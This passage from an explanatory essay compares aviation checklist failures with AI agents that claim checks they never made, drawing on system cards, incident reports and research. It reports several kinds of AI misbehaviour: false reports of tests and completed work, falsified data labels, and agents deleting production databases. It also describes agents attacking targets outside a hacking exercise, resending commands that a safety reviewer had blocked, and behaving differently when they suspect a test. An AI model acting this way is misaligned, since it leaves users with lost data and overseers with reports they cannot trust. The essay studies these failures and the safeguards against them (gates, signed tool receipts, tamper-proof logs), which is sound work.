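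CAST's *Takeoff Configuration Warning System (TCWS) Maintenance and Operational Assurance* (2022) asks manufacturers to find out which circuit breakers can disable the alarm, and airlines to make sure mechanics close them before releasing an aircraft. This would remove the cause of the Lanzarote failure even if the pilots never ran the test.

### Checklists that sense the controls

With a paper checklist, a pilot can say "set" even when the control is in the wrong position. Some newer aircraft have an electronic checklist connected to sensors. When the crew reach the flap item, they can't move on until the computer detects that they have set the flaps. The display also keeps their place, so they don't have to rely on memory after an interruption.

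CAST's *Aircraft Design Features to Facilitate Proper Takeoff Configuration* (2020) recommends such checklists for new designs. It also suggests a button for testing the aircraft's settings before the aircraft enters the runway, and a system that compares the flap setting with the figures the crew entered in the flight computer. CAST did not expect manufacturers to fit these features to existing aircraft, so crews of older types will keep using paper checklists.

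Sensors suit checklist items with a physical position and a known correct value, such as the hydraulic pumps on Continental 1943 and the pressurisation selector on Helios 522. A sensor cannot detect whether the pilots have held a proper takeoff briefing, which the Spanair crew left out. On Air Florida 90, a sensor could have confirmed that the engine anti-ice was off, but the captain had already reported that correctly. The computer would also have needed data showing that the weather called for anti-ice.

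An automatic check can also miss an error because its standard is too broad. In July 2014 the first officer of a Jetstar Airbus A320 at Sydney set the flaps to position 2, as the crew had originally planned, and pressed the button that tests the takeoff settings. The test missed the mismatch because it did not compare the flap lever with the setting in the flight computer, according to AeroInside's *Jetstar A320 at Sydney on Jul 28th 2014*. The crew noticed the mismatch only in the air. Some other aircraft types do make this comparison, as *Takeoff Configuration Warning Systems (TOCWS)* notes, but it still depends on the crew entering the right figure.

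The evidence that electronic checklists prevent flapless takeoffs is thin. CAST's group relied on its own pilots, who said that the new features had greatly improved their awareness of the aircraft's settings or reduced distractions. It did not compare error rates on aircraft with and without the features. There is still a strong reason to expect these checklists to help, because a pilot who answers from habit cannot change the flap sensor's reading. But if the checklist and the takeoff warning use the same sensor, a single fault could make both fail.

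## AI agents that report checks they did not make

An electronic checklist moves on only when a sensor shows that the crew have set the control. An AI agent's report on its work has no such link to what it did unless its developers add one. The agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out its requests. When the model writes a tool call, the program runs the command, logs it and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing more. At the end, the model writes a message telling the user what it has done. It generates "I ran the tests and they all passed" in the same way as any other sentence, and it can do so even when the log contains no test run.

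Most current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. A check can therefore leave traces in the chain of thought, the log and the final message, and it can be empty in three ways.

| Behaviour | What the log contains | What the agent writes |
|---|---|---|
| False claim of a check | No such tool call | A final message reporting that it ran or verified something |
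| Disregarded result | The call and its result | Further steps, or a report, that do not fit the result |
| Check without effect | Often no call at all | "Let me verify" in the reasoning, followed by the answer it would have given anyway |

Anyone with access to an agent's log can expose a false claim to have made a check by comparing the log with the agent's final message. A written check that has no effect on the agent's answer is much harder to spot, because it reads just like one that does. To detect it, researchers have to alter the text of the check and see whether the answer changes.

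### Claims of actions that never happened

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, claimed to have run code although it had no tool for doing so. The version released that month could run Python and browse the web, according to OpenAI (2025). False claims were therefore harder to recognise, because the model might really have run the code, and the only way to find out was to check the log.

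OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on safety tests of the company's flagship model, compares how often several models make such claims. In one test, OpenAI gives the models coding tasks and counts misleading statements in their final messages, including false reports of completed actions, access to tools, verification and work continuing in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements four times as often as Astra. OpenAI later ran a slightly updated version of the test on two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was nearly eight times GPT-6 Sol's, and GPT-5.6 Luna's was more than three times GPT-6 Luna's.

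These ratios do not show how often users encounter false reports. OpenAI chose the tasks because they tended to elicit dishonesty, and it left out the standard instructions that discourage it in its own products. The count also includes other ways of misleading users besides claiming checks that were not made, such as promising to keep working in the background.

In another test, OpenAI gave the models a question that would normally need a web search, but made the search tool unavailable. A model failed if its final message did not mention the missing tool. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra, and in the updated version nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol. A model can fail this test without writing anything false, but a user who asks for current information and gets an answer with no warning will probably assume that the agent looked it up.

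OpenAI also tried to estimate how Astra would behave in ordinary work. It took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new ending, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then looked for 11 kinds of misbehaviour and graded each case from 0 to 4.

It flagged 13.62 percent of Astra's tasks at the mild grades, 1 and 2, compared with 19.46 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI says most misbehaviour in its coding traffic is mild, and gives overstating confidence and overclaiming success as examples. False claims of checks are therefore only part of Astra's 13.62 percent. Flags at grade 3 or above were rare. Astra had 34 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 73.

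The monitor relied on the models' reasoning to judge them, which weakens the comparison. The same system card reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning, so some of the fall in flags could come from reasoning that reveals less. The coding test is less affected by this problem because it is based on what the model told the user.

Astra's reasoning also mentioned more often that the task might be a test, in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned this, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

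Anthropic's models have made similar errors. The company's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives examples of research work in which the model fell short of a human. The blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Opus 4.8* that most of these examples involved fabrication, failure to follow instructions, skipping an easy verification or ignoring a correction. Because the examples were selected, they don't show how often such errors occur, but they do show that a model may skip a check even when it would take very little effort.

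### Results that the agent disregarded

In July 2025 a user of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, lost files after the agent tried to create a new folder. The command failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and moved the files to a folder that did not exist. The agent did run these commands, but it would have found the mistake if it had listed the folder's contents before moving anything.

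The same month, Replit's coding agent deleted a user's live database after he had told it to change nothing. It then incorrectly told him that he could not restore the data.

Incidents like these become known because somebody lost something, so they have the same limitation as accident reports. Controlled tests give a better idea of how often agents disregard the results they receive.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one such test, reported in the Astra system card. It gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by writing malicious code for an open-source project, though it could not reach any real system.

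In the runs that AISI examined, Astra often asked the user for permission before acting (81 percent), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 percent). In some of those cases, its reasoning had correctly identified the messages as automated, but it still acted as though the user had approved. It failed there at the last of the four steps of a real check.

Astra's reasoning about the limits of the task was no more reliable. In a group of runs especially likely to go wrong, it considered those limits every time and still often broke them. Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Air Florida's manual had left a similar gap by making the use of anti-ice depend on whether snow counted as wet.

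AISI warns that Astra often considered whether the environment might be simulated, and was sometimes right about the clues. If it attacked only when it had correctly identified the targets as fake, the result would be weaker evidence of how it would behave in real work. AISI had not determined whether this was the case, but it noted that models from other companies had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

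Agents can also disregard a check that another model has made. In Codex's Auto-review feature, a second model examines certain commands and blocks unsafe ones. In OpenAI test runs that started just after such a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5 percent of runs, and Astra never did. Sol nearly always tried by sending a similar command again, although the refusal message included an instruction not to.

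The clearest case of misreported results comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. It had models label data in a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction.

Apollo also ran the task 20,000 times with prompts that explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra falsified nothing. At the earlier rate, it would have falsified about 34 runs, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Astra could evidently label the data properly, and whether it did depended partly on how the prompt described the task.

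Apollo was cautious about the low rates. In 41.1 percent of samples at the second-highest setting and 50.6 percent at the highest, Astra's reasoning included a statement that it might be in a test. A model that behaves well because it has detected a test may behave differently in real use.

### "Let me verify" in the reasoning

When a reasoning model solves a maths problem, it often reaches an answer, writes something like "wait, let me check that", and works through the problem again. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this changes the answer. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight models, on five sets of maths problems ranging from fairly easy to competition level. Another language model marked every place where a solution reached a possible answer. People reviewed 426 of these markings and accepted 94 percent.

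The researchers called the text between one answer and the next a reflection, and sorted reflections by whether and how the answer changed. In over 90 percent of reflections, the model either kept a correct answer or repeated the same wrong one. Reflections that corrected a wrong answer usually made up less than 2 percent. Yet the text after the first answer made up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the output, depending on the model.

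Most of the first answers were right, so there was usually nothing to correct, just as pilots usually find the flaps already set when they check them. These figures therefore do not show that the checking was useless. A better measure is how often a model corrects a wrong answer. Kang and colleagues report that in some small models they trained, the answer after a wrong one was right only about 4 to 6 percent of the time.

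Even a passage that repeats the old answer might have been capable of changing it. To test for that, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tampered with the reasoning of eleven models, one sentence at a time. The procedure has three parts:

1. Stop the model just after the sentence, make it answer at once, and record how much probability it gives to the answer it reached with its full reasoning.
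2. Change the numbers in the sentence by up to 3 and repeat. The difference in probability shows how much the answer needs that sentence.
3. Change the numbers in all the earlier sentences, then compare the original and altered versions of the sentence again. This shows whether the sentence can lead the model to its answer when the rest of the reasoning no longer supports it.

They call the average size of the two differences the True-Thinking Score (TTS):

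TTS = ½ × (|difference with earlier steps intact| + |difference with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose that altering a sentence lowers the probability from 90 to 70 percent when the earlier steps are intact, and from 30 to 20 percent when they are not. The sentence's score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.20 + 0.10) = 0.15. The researchers class a sentence as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it shifts the probability by an average of at most half a percentage point.

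On MATH, a standard set of problems, nearly 60 percent of the sentences Qwen3.6-35B wrote were decorative. The share was about 35 percent for the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these sentences were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one example, a model calculated the side of an octagon as 4.14 inches, wrote that it would compute the figure "more accurately", and got 4.14 again. Every sentence in the second calculation scored below 0.005.

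A low score is weaker evidence of a fake check than it first seems. If the model is already sure of a correct answer, even a sound check will hardly change its confidence. A model may also ignore an altered check because the alteration is plainly wrong. In another example, changing a 1 to a 4 in a trigonometric identity barely affected the model's confidence in its answer. The model may never have used the check, or it may have been right to disregard the mistake.

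A further experiment avoids this problem. Zhao and colleagues looked for cases in which the earlier steps contained planted errors, the model's own check was correct, and the model still followed the errors to a wrong answer. They then adjusted the model's internal activity while it processed the check, pushing it towards the pattern they had found in sentences with high scores. At best, this recovered about 51 percent of the cases. The model could therefore use the correct information in its check, but had not done so. Because the researchers selected only cases that had failed, the figure cannot show how common such failures are. The experiment also used planted errors rather than errors the models had made themselves.

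The Astra system card includes strange evidence that a model's written reasoning can be unrelated to its answer. OpenAI asked models which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told them not to reason about the question. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a ceramic mug by a window, then gave the right answer. This is an easy case because answering depends more on recalling a fact than on reasoning. But OpenAI also found that Astra can do far more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning. The more a model can do this way, the less readers can learn from a written check about how it reached its answer.

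### Errors that self-checking does catch

Some written reasoning clearly does matter. OpenAI tested whether its models could secretly solve hard maths problems while doing a programming task. GPT-6 Sol nearly always failed some problems that it usually solved when it could work on them openly. Zhao and colleagues found that deleting the highest-scoring sentences from a model's reasoning quickly ruined its accuracy, but deleting up to half of the sentences, starting with the lowest-scoring, did little harm.

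Checking after the first answer also helps. Kang and colleagues found that final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers, depending on the model. They also forced one model, Qwen3-8B, to stop as soon as it had produced an answer. The table shows their accuracy figures as error rates.

| Problem set | Errors when stopped at the first answer | Errors with full reasoning | Share of errors removed |
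|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 (easiest) | 5.6% | 2.6% | 54% |
| AMC | 10.0% | 7.0% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 22.1% | 17.9% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 35.0% | 29.2% | 17% |
| Olympiad Bench | 23.1% | 19.8% | 14% |
| Average | 19.1% | 15.3% | 20% |

On average, the reasoning after the first answer removed about a fifth of the errors, a respectable share for text that the paper describes as mostly confirmatory. The paper also found that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones, and interpreted this as misplaced effort. In the table, however, reflection removed the largest share of errors on the easiest set, which suggests that the effort may be less misplaced than the paper concludes.

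The true benefit is probably somewhat smaller. A small model was used to detect when Qwen3-8B had reached an answer, and it may sometimes have stopped the reasoning too soon. That would explain why stopping the reasoning lowered the score by 3.8 points, slightly more than the largest gain in the direct comparison of first and final answers.

Maths suits self-checking because a problem has one right answer, which the model can work out again by another method. Open-ended tasks, which have no single right answer, may be harder to check. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested whether models repeat the same kind of failure after reflecting on an open-ended task, and reported systematic failures in their reflection.

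### How training could produce empty checks

A model first learns to write by imitating text, in which people who describe their work often mention that they checked it. The model is therefore likely to end a report on a piece of code with "I tested this and it works." People usually write that sentence after running a test, but a model can learn to write it without learning that a test should come first.

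Kang and colleagues tested a version of this explanation on maths. They took solutions in which the correct answer appeared more than six times and cut them off after the first appearance, the second, and so on up to the sixth. This gave six sets of training examples with the same total length but different amounts of checking. They trained two small models on each set.

The models trained on the most checking learned to produce more of it, adding an average of 5,636 tokens (words or parts of words) of reflection to each solution. They scored 4.05 points higher than the models trained on the least, but nearly all of that gain came from better first answers. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared two other models before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

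| Training | Gain from better first answers | Gain from reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions with more checking (average of two models) | 3.75 points | 0.3 points |
| Reinforcement learning, 7-billion-parameter model | 7.7 points | 0.1 points |
| Reinforcement learning, 32-billion-parameter model | 4.6 points | 0.3 points |

The researchers suggest, but did not test, that training on solutions with more checking improves first answers because it exposes the model to several ways of solving each problem. Whatever the reason, developers have an incentive to keep these solutions because they raise scores, even though they do little to help the model correct itself.

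Kang and colleagues found that training models on more examples of checks that caught an error did not make them better at turning a wrong answer into a right one. They collected about 6,000 problems, each with one solution that corrected an error and another that only confirmed a right answer, and trained models on mixtures containing from none to all of the correcting kind. The models' accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points. Both models were small, with seven and eight billion parameters, and they learned only by imitation, so the result may not hold for larger models or other methods.

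Reinforcement learning on maths usually rewards only the final answer. A correct solution gets the same reward whether it ends with a careful check or an empty one, so training does not directly favour careful checking. This explanation fits the results in the table, but the experiments did not test it by comparing different rewards.

False reports to users could come from a reward that depends on the report itself. Suppose that a grader reads an agent's final message but cannot easily compare it with the log. It gives full marks, 1, for a message that claims successful tests, and 0.6 for one that admits the agent could not run them. If it catches a false claim, it gives 0. With a 20 percent chance of catching one, the average marks are:

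- **False claim:** 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8
- **Honest admission:** 0.6

Training would then reinforce the false claim. In this example, honesty earns a higher reward only if the grader catches more than 40 percent of false claims. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a habit of false reporting can grow even if no one intends it and the model has no plan to deceive.

OpenAI's diagnosis is compatible with this. OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding mostly to models being too eager to complete the task and reading the user's instructions too permissively. It also treats deceptive reports as a likely sign that a model puts finishing the task ahead of other things. But this is an interpretation of the models' behaviour, and OpenAI did not test it by changing the reward alone. For Astra, it changed many parts of training, from the initial training data to the grading during reinforcement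 learning. The drop in misleading reports suggests that training can reduce them, but it does not show which change was responsible.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI has trained away one known failure after another without fixing the underlying tendency. As evidence, it cites Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, which is enormous in some specialised tests but only two- or threefold in realistic office work.

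The post overstates its case. It describes the mild flags in the Codex simulation as almost equally common for the two models, but the system card's figures are 13.62 and 19.46 percent. The two- or threefold gap in office work applies only when the agents have a written policy on when to ask for approval. Without the policy, Astra caused unintended harm in 3.4 percent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 18.8 percent, a gap of more than fivefold.

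The post's argument still reasonably applies to false reports. A model can learn to avoid the kinds of false claim its developer looks for and go on making others. OpenAI replies that it built several of its tests after Astra's training finished, so the training could not have aimed at them. But the two it identifies, on Auto-review and on warnings in the working environment, measure whether the model respects restrictions, not whether it tells the truth about its own checks.

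## Making an agent's check real: what carries over from the cockpit and what does not

Training may make false reports rarer, but developers can also build safeguards so that an empty check does no harm. Suppose a company's coding agent meets a login error on a staging system, where developers test changes before release, and decides to delete the staging database and build a new one. Before any deletion, it must confirm that it has the right database, that the database is on staging rather than the live "production" system, and that the last backup is less than 24 hours old. The first two conditions hold, but the last backup is 41 days old, so the agent should stop.

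| Kind of check | What the log records | What the agent writes |
|---|---|---|
| Item never raised | `delete orders-db` → `deleted` | "I removed the faulty database and the login error has gone." |
| Answer from memory | `delete orders-db` → `deleted` | "Target orders-db, environment staging, backup from last night. Deleting now." |
| State read but not compared | `describe orders-db` → `staging, last backup 41 days ago`, then `delete orders-db` → `deleted` | "Target orders-db, environment staging, last backup 41 days ago. Deleting now." |
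| Real check | `describe orders-db` → `staging, last backup 41 days ago` | "The backup is 41 days old and the limit is 24 hours. I have deleted nothing. Please make a new backup." |

An agent that never mentions the backup is like the captain of Continental 1943, who skipped the hydraulics item. An agent that answers from memory can give a reply as specific as "fifteen, fifteen, green light" on Delta 1141 without having checked anything. An agent that reports a 41-day-old backup and deletes anyway repeats the error of Air Florida 90's captain, who accurately answered "off" and went ahead anyway. A real check compares the observed value with the required one, as Spanair 5022's final items should have done for the flaps.

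A similar case occurred on 24 April 2026, when an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*). The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only" and had not verified this (Jacobs, *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*). That explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards.

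According to the founder, the backups sat on the same volume as the live data, and one call could wipe both without any confirmation. An agent could therefore have correctly confirmed that a recent backup existed and still destroyed it. The rule in the example should also require a backup that the deletion can't reach. PocketOS still had a usable backup, but it was three months old. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 also mistook a production system for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data.

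### What the comparison gets right

Routine checks nearly always come out the same way. If one deletion in 200 has something wrong with it, an agent that always writes "confirmed" will be right 199 times. People will rarely have a reason to complain, and training based only on results will have little to correct. A pilot who answers checklist items without looking will also nearly always be right, and will rarely be corrected.

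Harder work is different. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on a set of command-line tasks. They identified when each agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that state in a fresh environment and ran the official tests on it. This showed whether the solution was right when the agent checked it.

The agents checked their work in 99.53 percent of these runs but detected only 61.43 percent of the wrong solutions. When a check found no fault, the solution was right only 51.52 percent of the time. These averages imply that very roughly a third of the first solutions were right. The agents had plenty of errors to find, so their misses don't fit the cockpit explanation that people stop seeing things that are rarely wrong. Many of their checks were probably real but too weak to catch the errors.

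### Where the comparison breaks down

The NTSB had to infer that the first officer at Dallas had not looked at the gauges, but an agent's log shows whether it took a reading. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents that build or improve other agents, compared the coding agents' final reports with the recorded actions. The records contradicted nine reports, and in all nine the agent had claimed completion. In four of those nine, the final version of the code had never been run. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure, so an agent's admission of failure seems safer to believe than its claim of success.

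People who judge an agent only by what it writes can be wrong about what it did. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), human annotators and an automatic scorer disagreed about 18 runs. In eight of those, the agent described a plausible result without calling any tool.

But the log may not match what the computer did, because it records the command the agent issued, and other software can alter that command before it runs. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 47,828 commands from real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code's command tool had altered 12.0 percent of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When the tool changed backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error 80.7 percent of the time.

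Comparing the system before and after an agent's work can reveal changes the agent did not report. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), the model llama-3.3-70b made an irreversible change while saying it had refused to in 12 of 16 runs. Graders who relied on the transcript would have scored those runs as safe. Two other models did this in only one of their 16 damaging runs, so the behavior may be specific to llama-3.3-70b.

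A second difference is that one agent usually does both pilots' jobs. It raises each checklist item and answers it from the same conversation history, including any mistaken assumption that the database has a fresh backup. The first officers at Dallas and Madrid also had to catch their own omissions. A second copy of the same model, given the same history, might make the same error. This is an inference, because none of the trials discussed here compares a model's checks on itself with an independent model's checks.

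The incentives differ too. A pilot gains nothing by answering "set" when a control is not set, and he could die in the crash that follows. A model faces no physical danger, and training may have rewarded it for a convincing report. Advice that assumes the checker wants the right answer, such as pointing at each control, may therefore work less well for a model. However, an agent is usually under less time pressure than a pilot, so it can take another minute to run a query or wait for a person.

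### Quoting the observed value

Degani and Wiener advise answering with actual values. An agent's answer should also name the tool output it came from. In the database example, the agent would write "last backup 41 days ago, from call 17", and software could look up call 17. This check would catch an answer from memory, which has no call to cite, but it would miss an agent that read the backup date without comparing it with the limit.

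Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, found that models, like pilots, can report the facts correctly and still fail to reach the right verdict. In one condition, a model reported the facts of a software test correctly in 40 of 50 responses. It reached the right verdict in 32 of those 40 and wrongly declined to judge in the other eight.

A second trial gave two models records of test runs, some of them incomplete. All 122 verdicts were correct, but only 95 of the 128 outputs also had the facts right and claimed no more than the evidence supported. Sixteen misreported facts and another 11 claimed too much. A correct verdict therefore does not guarantee that the evidence quoted for it is accurate. Neither Gao nor the other trials discussed here tested whether requiring models to quote their evidence reduces false claims.

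An accurately quoted test result can still mislead. In one task, a model had to repair a "flush" command, which should send waiting text to the screen immediately. The model instead made every ordinary write send its text immediately, and left the flush command broken. The official test wrote some text, called flush, wrote more text, and then checked only whether a flush had happened at some point, so the model's change passed. An agent could quote that pass correctly, just as Air Florida's crew could read 2.04 correctly from a gauge with a blocked probe.

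### Blocking the deletion from outside the agent

A stronger remedy takes the decision away from the agent. Software between the agent and its tools, often called a gate, checks each request and blocks it until certain conditions are met. In the example, the gate would block `delete orders-db` until the log contained a `describe orders-db`. It works like a sensor-linked electronic checklist.

Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, tested such a rule in simulated bank customer service. The agent had to verify the customer's identity before changing any record. One version applied the rule based on which stage the program judged the conversation to have reached. Another applied it to every tool that could change a record. Both used the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro.

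| Version | Tasks with a change before verification | Tasks completed correctly | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.0091 |
| Gate tied to the stage of the conversation | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.0155 |
| Gate on the tools | 0% | 49.0% | $0.0224 |

With the gate on the tools, none of the 467 changes came before verification. The rule guarantees that result, so the more informative finding is that the agent completed about as many tasks as before, at roughly two and a half times the cost. The version that tied the gate to the stage failed because the program could misjudge the stage and let a change through. That version also restricted which tools the agent could use at each stage, which may explain some of the drop in task success.

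Instruction files helped less. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unauthorised changes in 41.7 percent of tasks without them and 15.6 percent with them, but the share of tasks it completed also fell, from 25.0 to 15.6 percent.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested four gates in simulated airline customer service. With the gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and a repeat with three times as many runs showed almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but they did not repeat that test. Newer models have since replaced both.

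One gate, much like the rule in the database example, blocked changes to any record the agent had not read. Of its 90 refusals, 70 were right, but success rose when the researchers removed it. Nearly all the benefit came from another gate, which looked up the booking itself and compared it with the airline's cancellation rules. All 161 of its refusals were right.

This suggests that the software should do the comparison instead of just making the agent look. For the staging database, the gate would check the environment and the backup's age, and block the action if either was wrong. An agent made to run `describe orders-db` could still ignore that the backup was 41 days old. This recommendation is an inference from one set of airline tasks, but the takeoff warning works on the same principle.

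A gate helps only if its rule is correct. Reddy and colleagues' baggage gate was right in only 2 of its 42 refusals. In one task, the agent was refused repeatedly and never found a permitted way to finish. Their gates also let requests through when they crashed. For a deletion, blocking the request would be safer, because otherwise the gate would fail silently, as the unpowered takeoff warning did at Detroit.

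The rule must also cover the right object. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a guard that stopped an agent from deleting a second email alias because the agent had checked only the previous one. But a system can require approval for an exact command without being able to infer which files the command will delete, as *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out. At PocketOS, a gate that looked only for the word "staging" might have let the deletion through.

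After a refusal, the agent still has to choose a sensible next step. In a worked example from *Soteria* (2026), a model tries to skip a required check, receives a list of available actions and then makes the check. Agents do not always recover this well. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models software repairs with a fault planted in the working environment, such as files they had no permission to change. When only outside help could fix the fault, the agents gathered enough evidence to establish this in 98.6 percent of runs, yet in about a third of the runs they continued to the 80-step limit.

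Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for asking a person for help. The share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34.0 to 6.7 percent, and the share with improper requests after the evidence was clear, such as guessing passwords, fell from 3.89 to 0.68 percent. One model hardly used the tool, and in a few runs the agent gave up on a task that would have recovered. In 35.7 percent of the requests for help, the agent only partly described its progress and what it had verified. For the staging database, these results support giving the agent an accepted way to finish without deleting anything.

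### Comparing the report with the log

Software can also compare an agent's report with the log before the user sees the report. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the program that runs the tools issues a signed receipt for every call. The model never has the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt. The model cites a receipt for each claim in its report, and the software checks that the receipt exists and that its contents match the claim.

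Basu tested this on 1,200 responses with planted errors and 600 without. The system caught 94.2 percent of claims about tool calls that never happened, 87.6 percent of wrong counts and 78.4 percent of invented web sources. The paper reports an overall rate of 91 percent, but the rates for its six equally common error types average about 87 percent. The check added about 12 milliseconds per response.

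It also wrongly flagged 4 percent of clean responses. Basu planted the errors and did not measure how often agents make them, but if we assume that one report in 100 contains an invented call, only about one warning in five would be right. Users might learn to ignore the warnings, as DC-9 pilots could learn to ignore the landing gear horn.

The agent must not be able to change the log of its actions. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes using separate software to record every command in files the agent can read but not change, then comparing those files with the agent's own account after each session. Such checks can be simple. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026), software looked for ten code repairs that agents had reported as done. Four failed the check because the software could not confirm both the named code and the place that used it. Ten cases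 are too few to estimate a failure rate.

These comparisons can come too late. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent booking flights said it could see the reservation page, which it had not captured, and then added two flights to a real calendar. A user can remove calendar entries but may not be able to recover a deleted database. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for specifying the intended result in advance and blocking any action that software can't verify against it. This assumes that the system runs the approved command faithfully, but Yang and colleagues show that it doesn't always do so.

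### Training agents to make checks

If a developer rewards an agent for testing its work repeatedly, the agent can run the same test several times and learn nothing, like a pilot who touches the checklist card without reading it. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) calls these "ritualistic behaviors". Its remedy is to penalise repeated or pointless commands without rewarding the agent for avoiding them. In the database example, the agent would lose marks for running `describe orders-db` five times but gain none for running it once.

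*VeriCUA* (2026) trains a model to judge whether another agent has completed its task. The reward depends on whether the verdict is correct and whether the judge probed the system. If it depended only on correctness, a correct verdict would get the same reward with or without probing. Probing is easy to confirm from the log, but it does not show that the judge used what it found.

Luo and colleagues taught checking by example instead. A smaller model produced a complete solution, then a stronger model took over to test and repair it. The researchers kept the runs that ended correctly and trained the smaller model to imitate only the stronger model's part.

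This raised three models' success rates on the command-line tasks by 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points. On a different set of coding tasks, one model lost 2.20 points and the other two gained. The trained models wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text but needed fewer exchanges with the computer, so they used slightly to moderately fewer tokens in total.

More than half of the average gain came after the first complete solution, whereas in Kang and colleagues' maths experiments nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. One likely reason for the difference is that a command-line agent gets new information when it runs a test, but a model rereading its own sums does not.

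Luo and colleagues measured whether the finished work was correct, but not whether the agents reported their checks truthfully. An agent trained this way might check its work better and still claim to have done a check it skipped.
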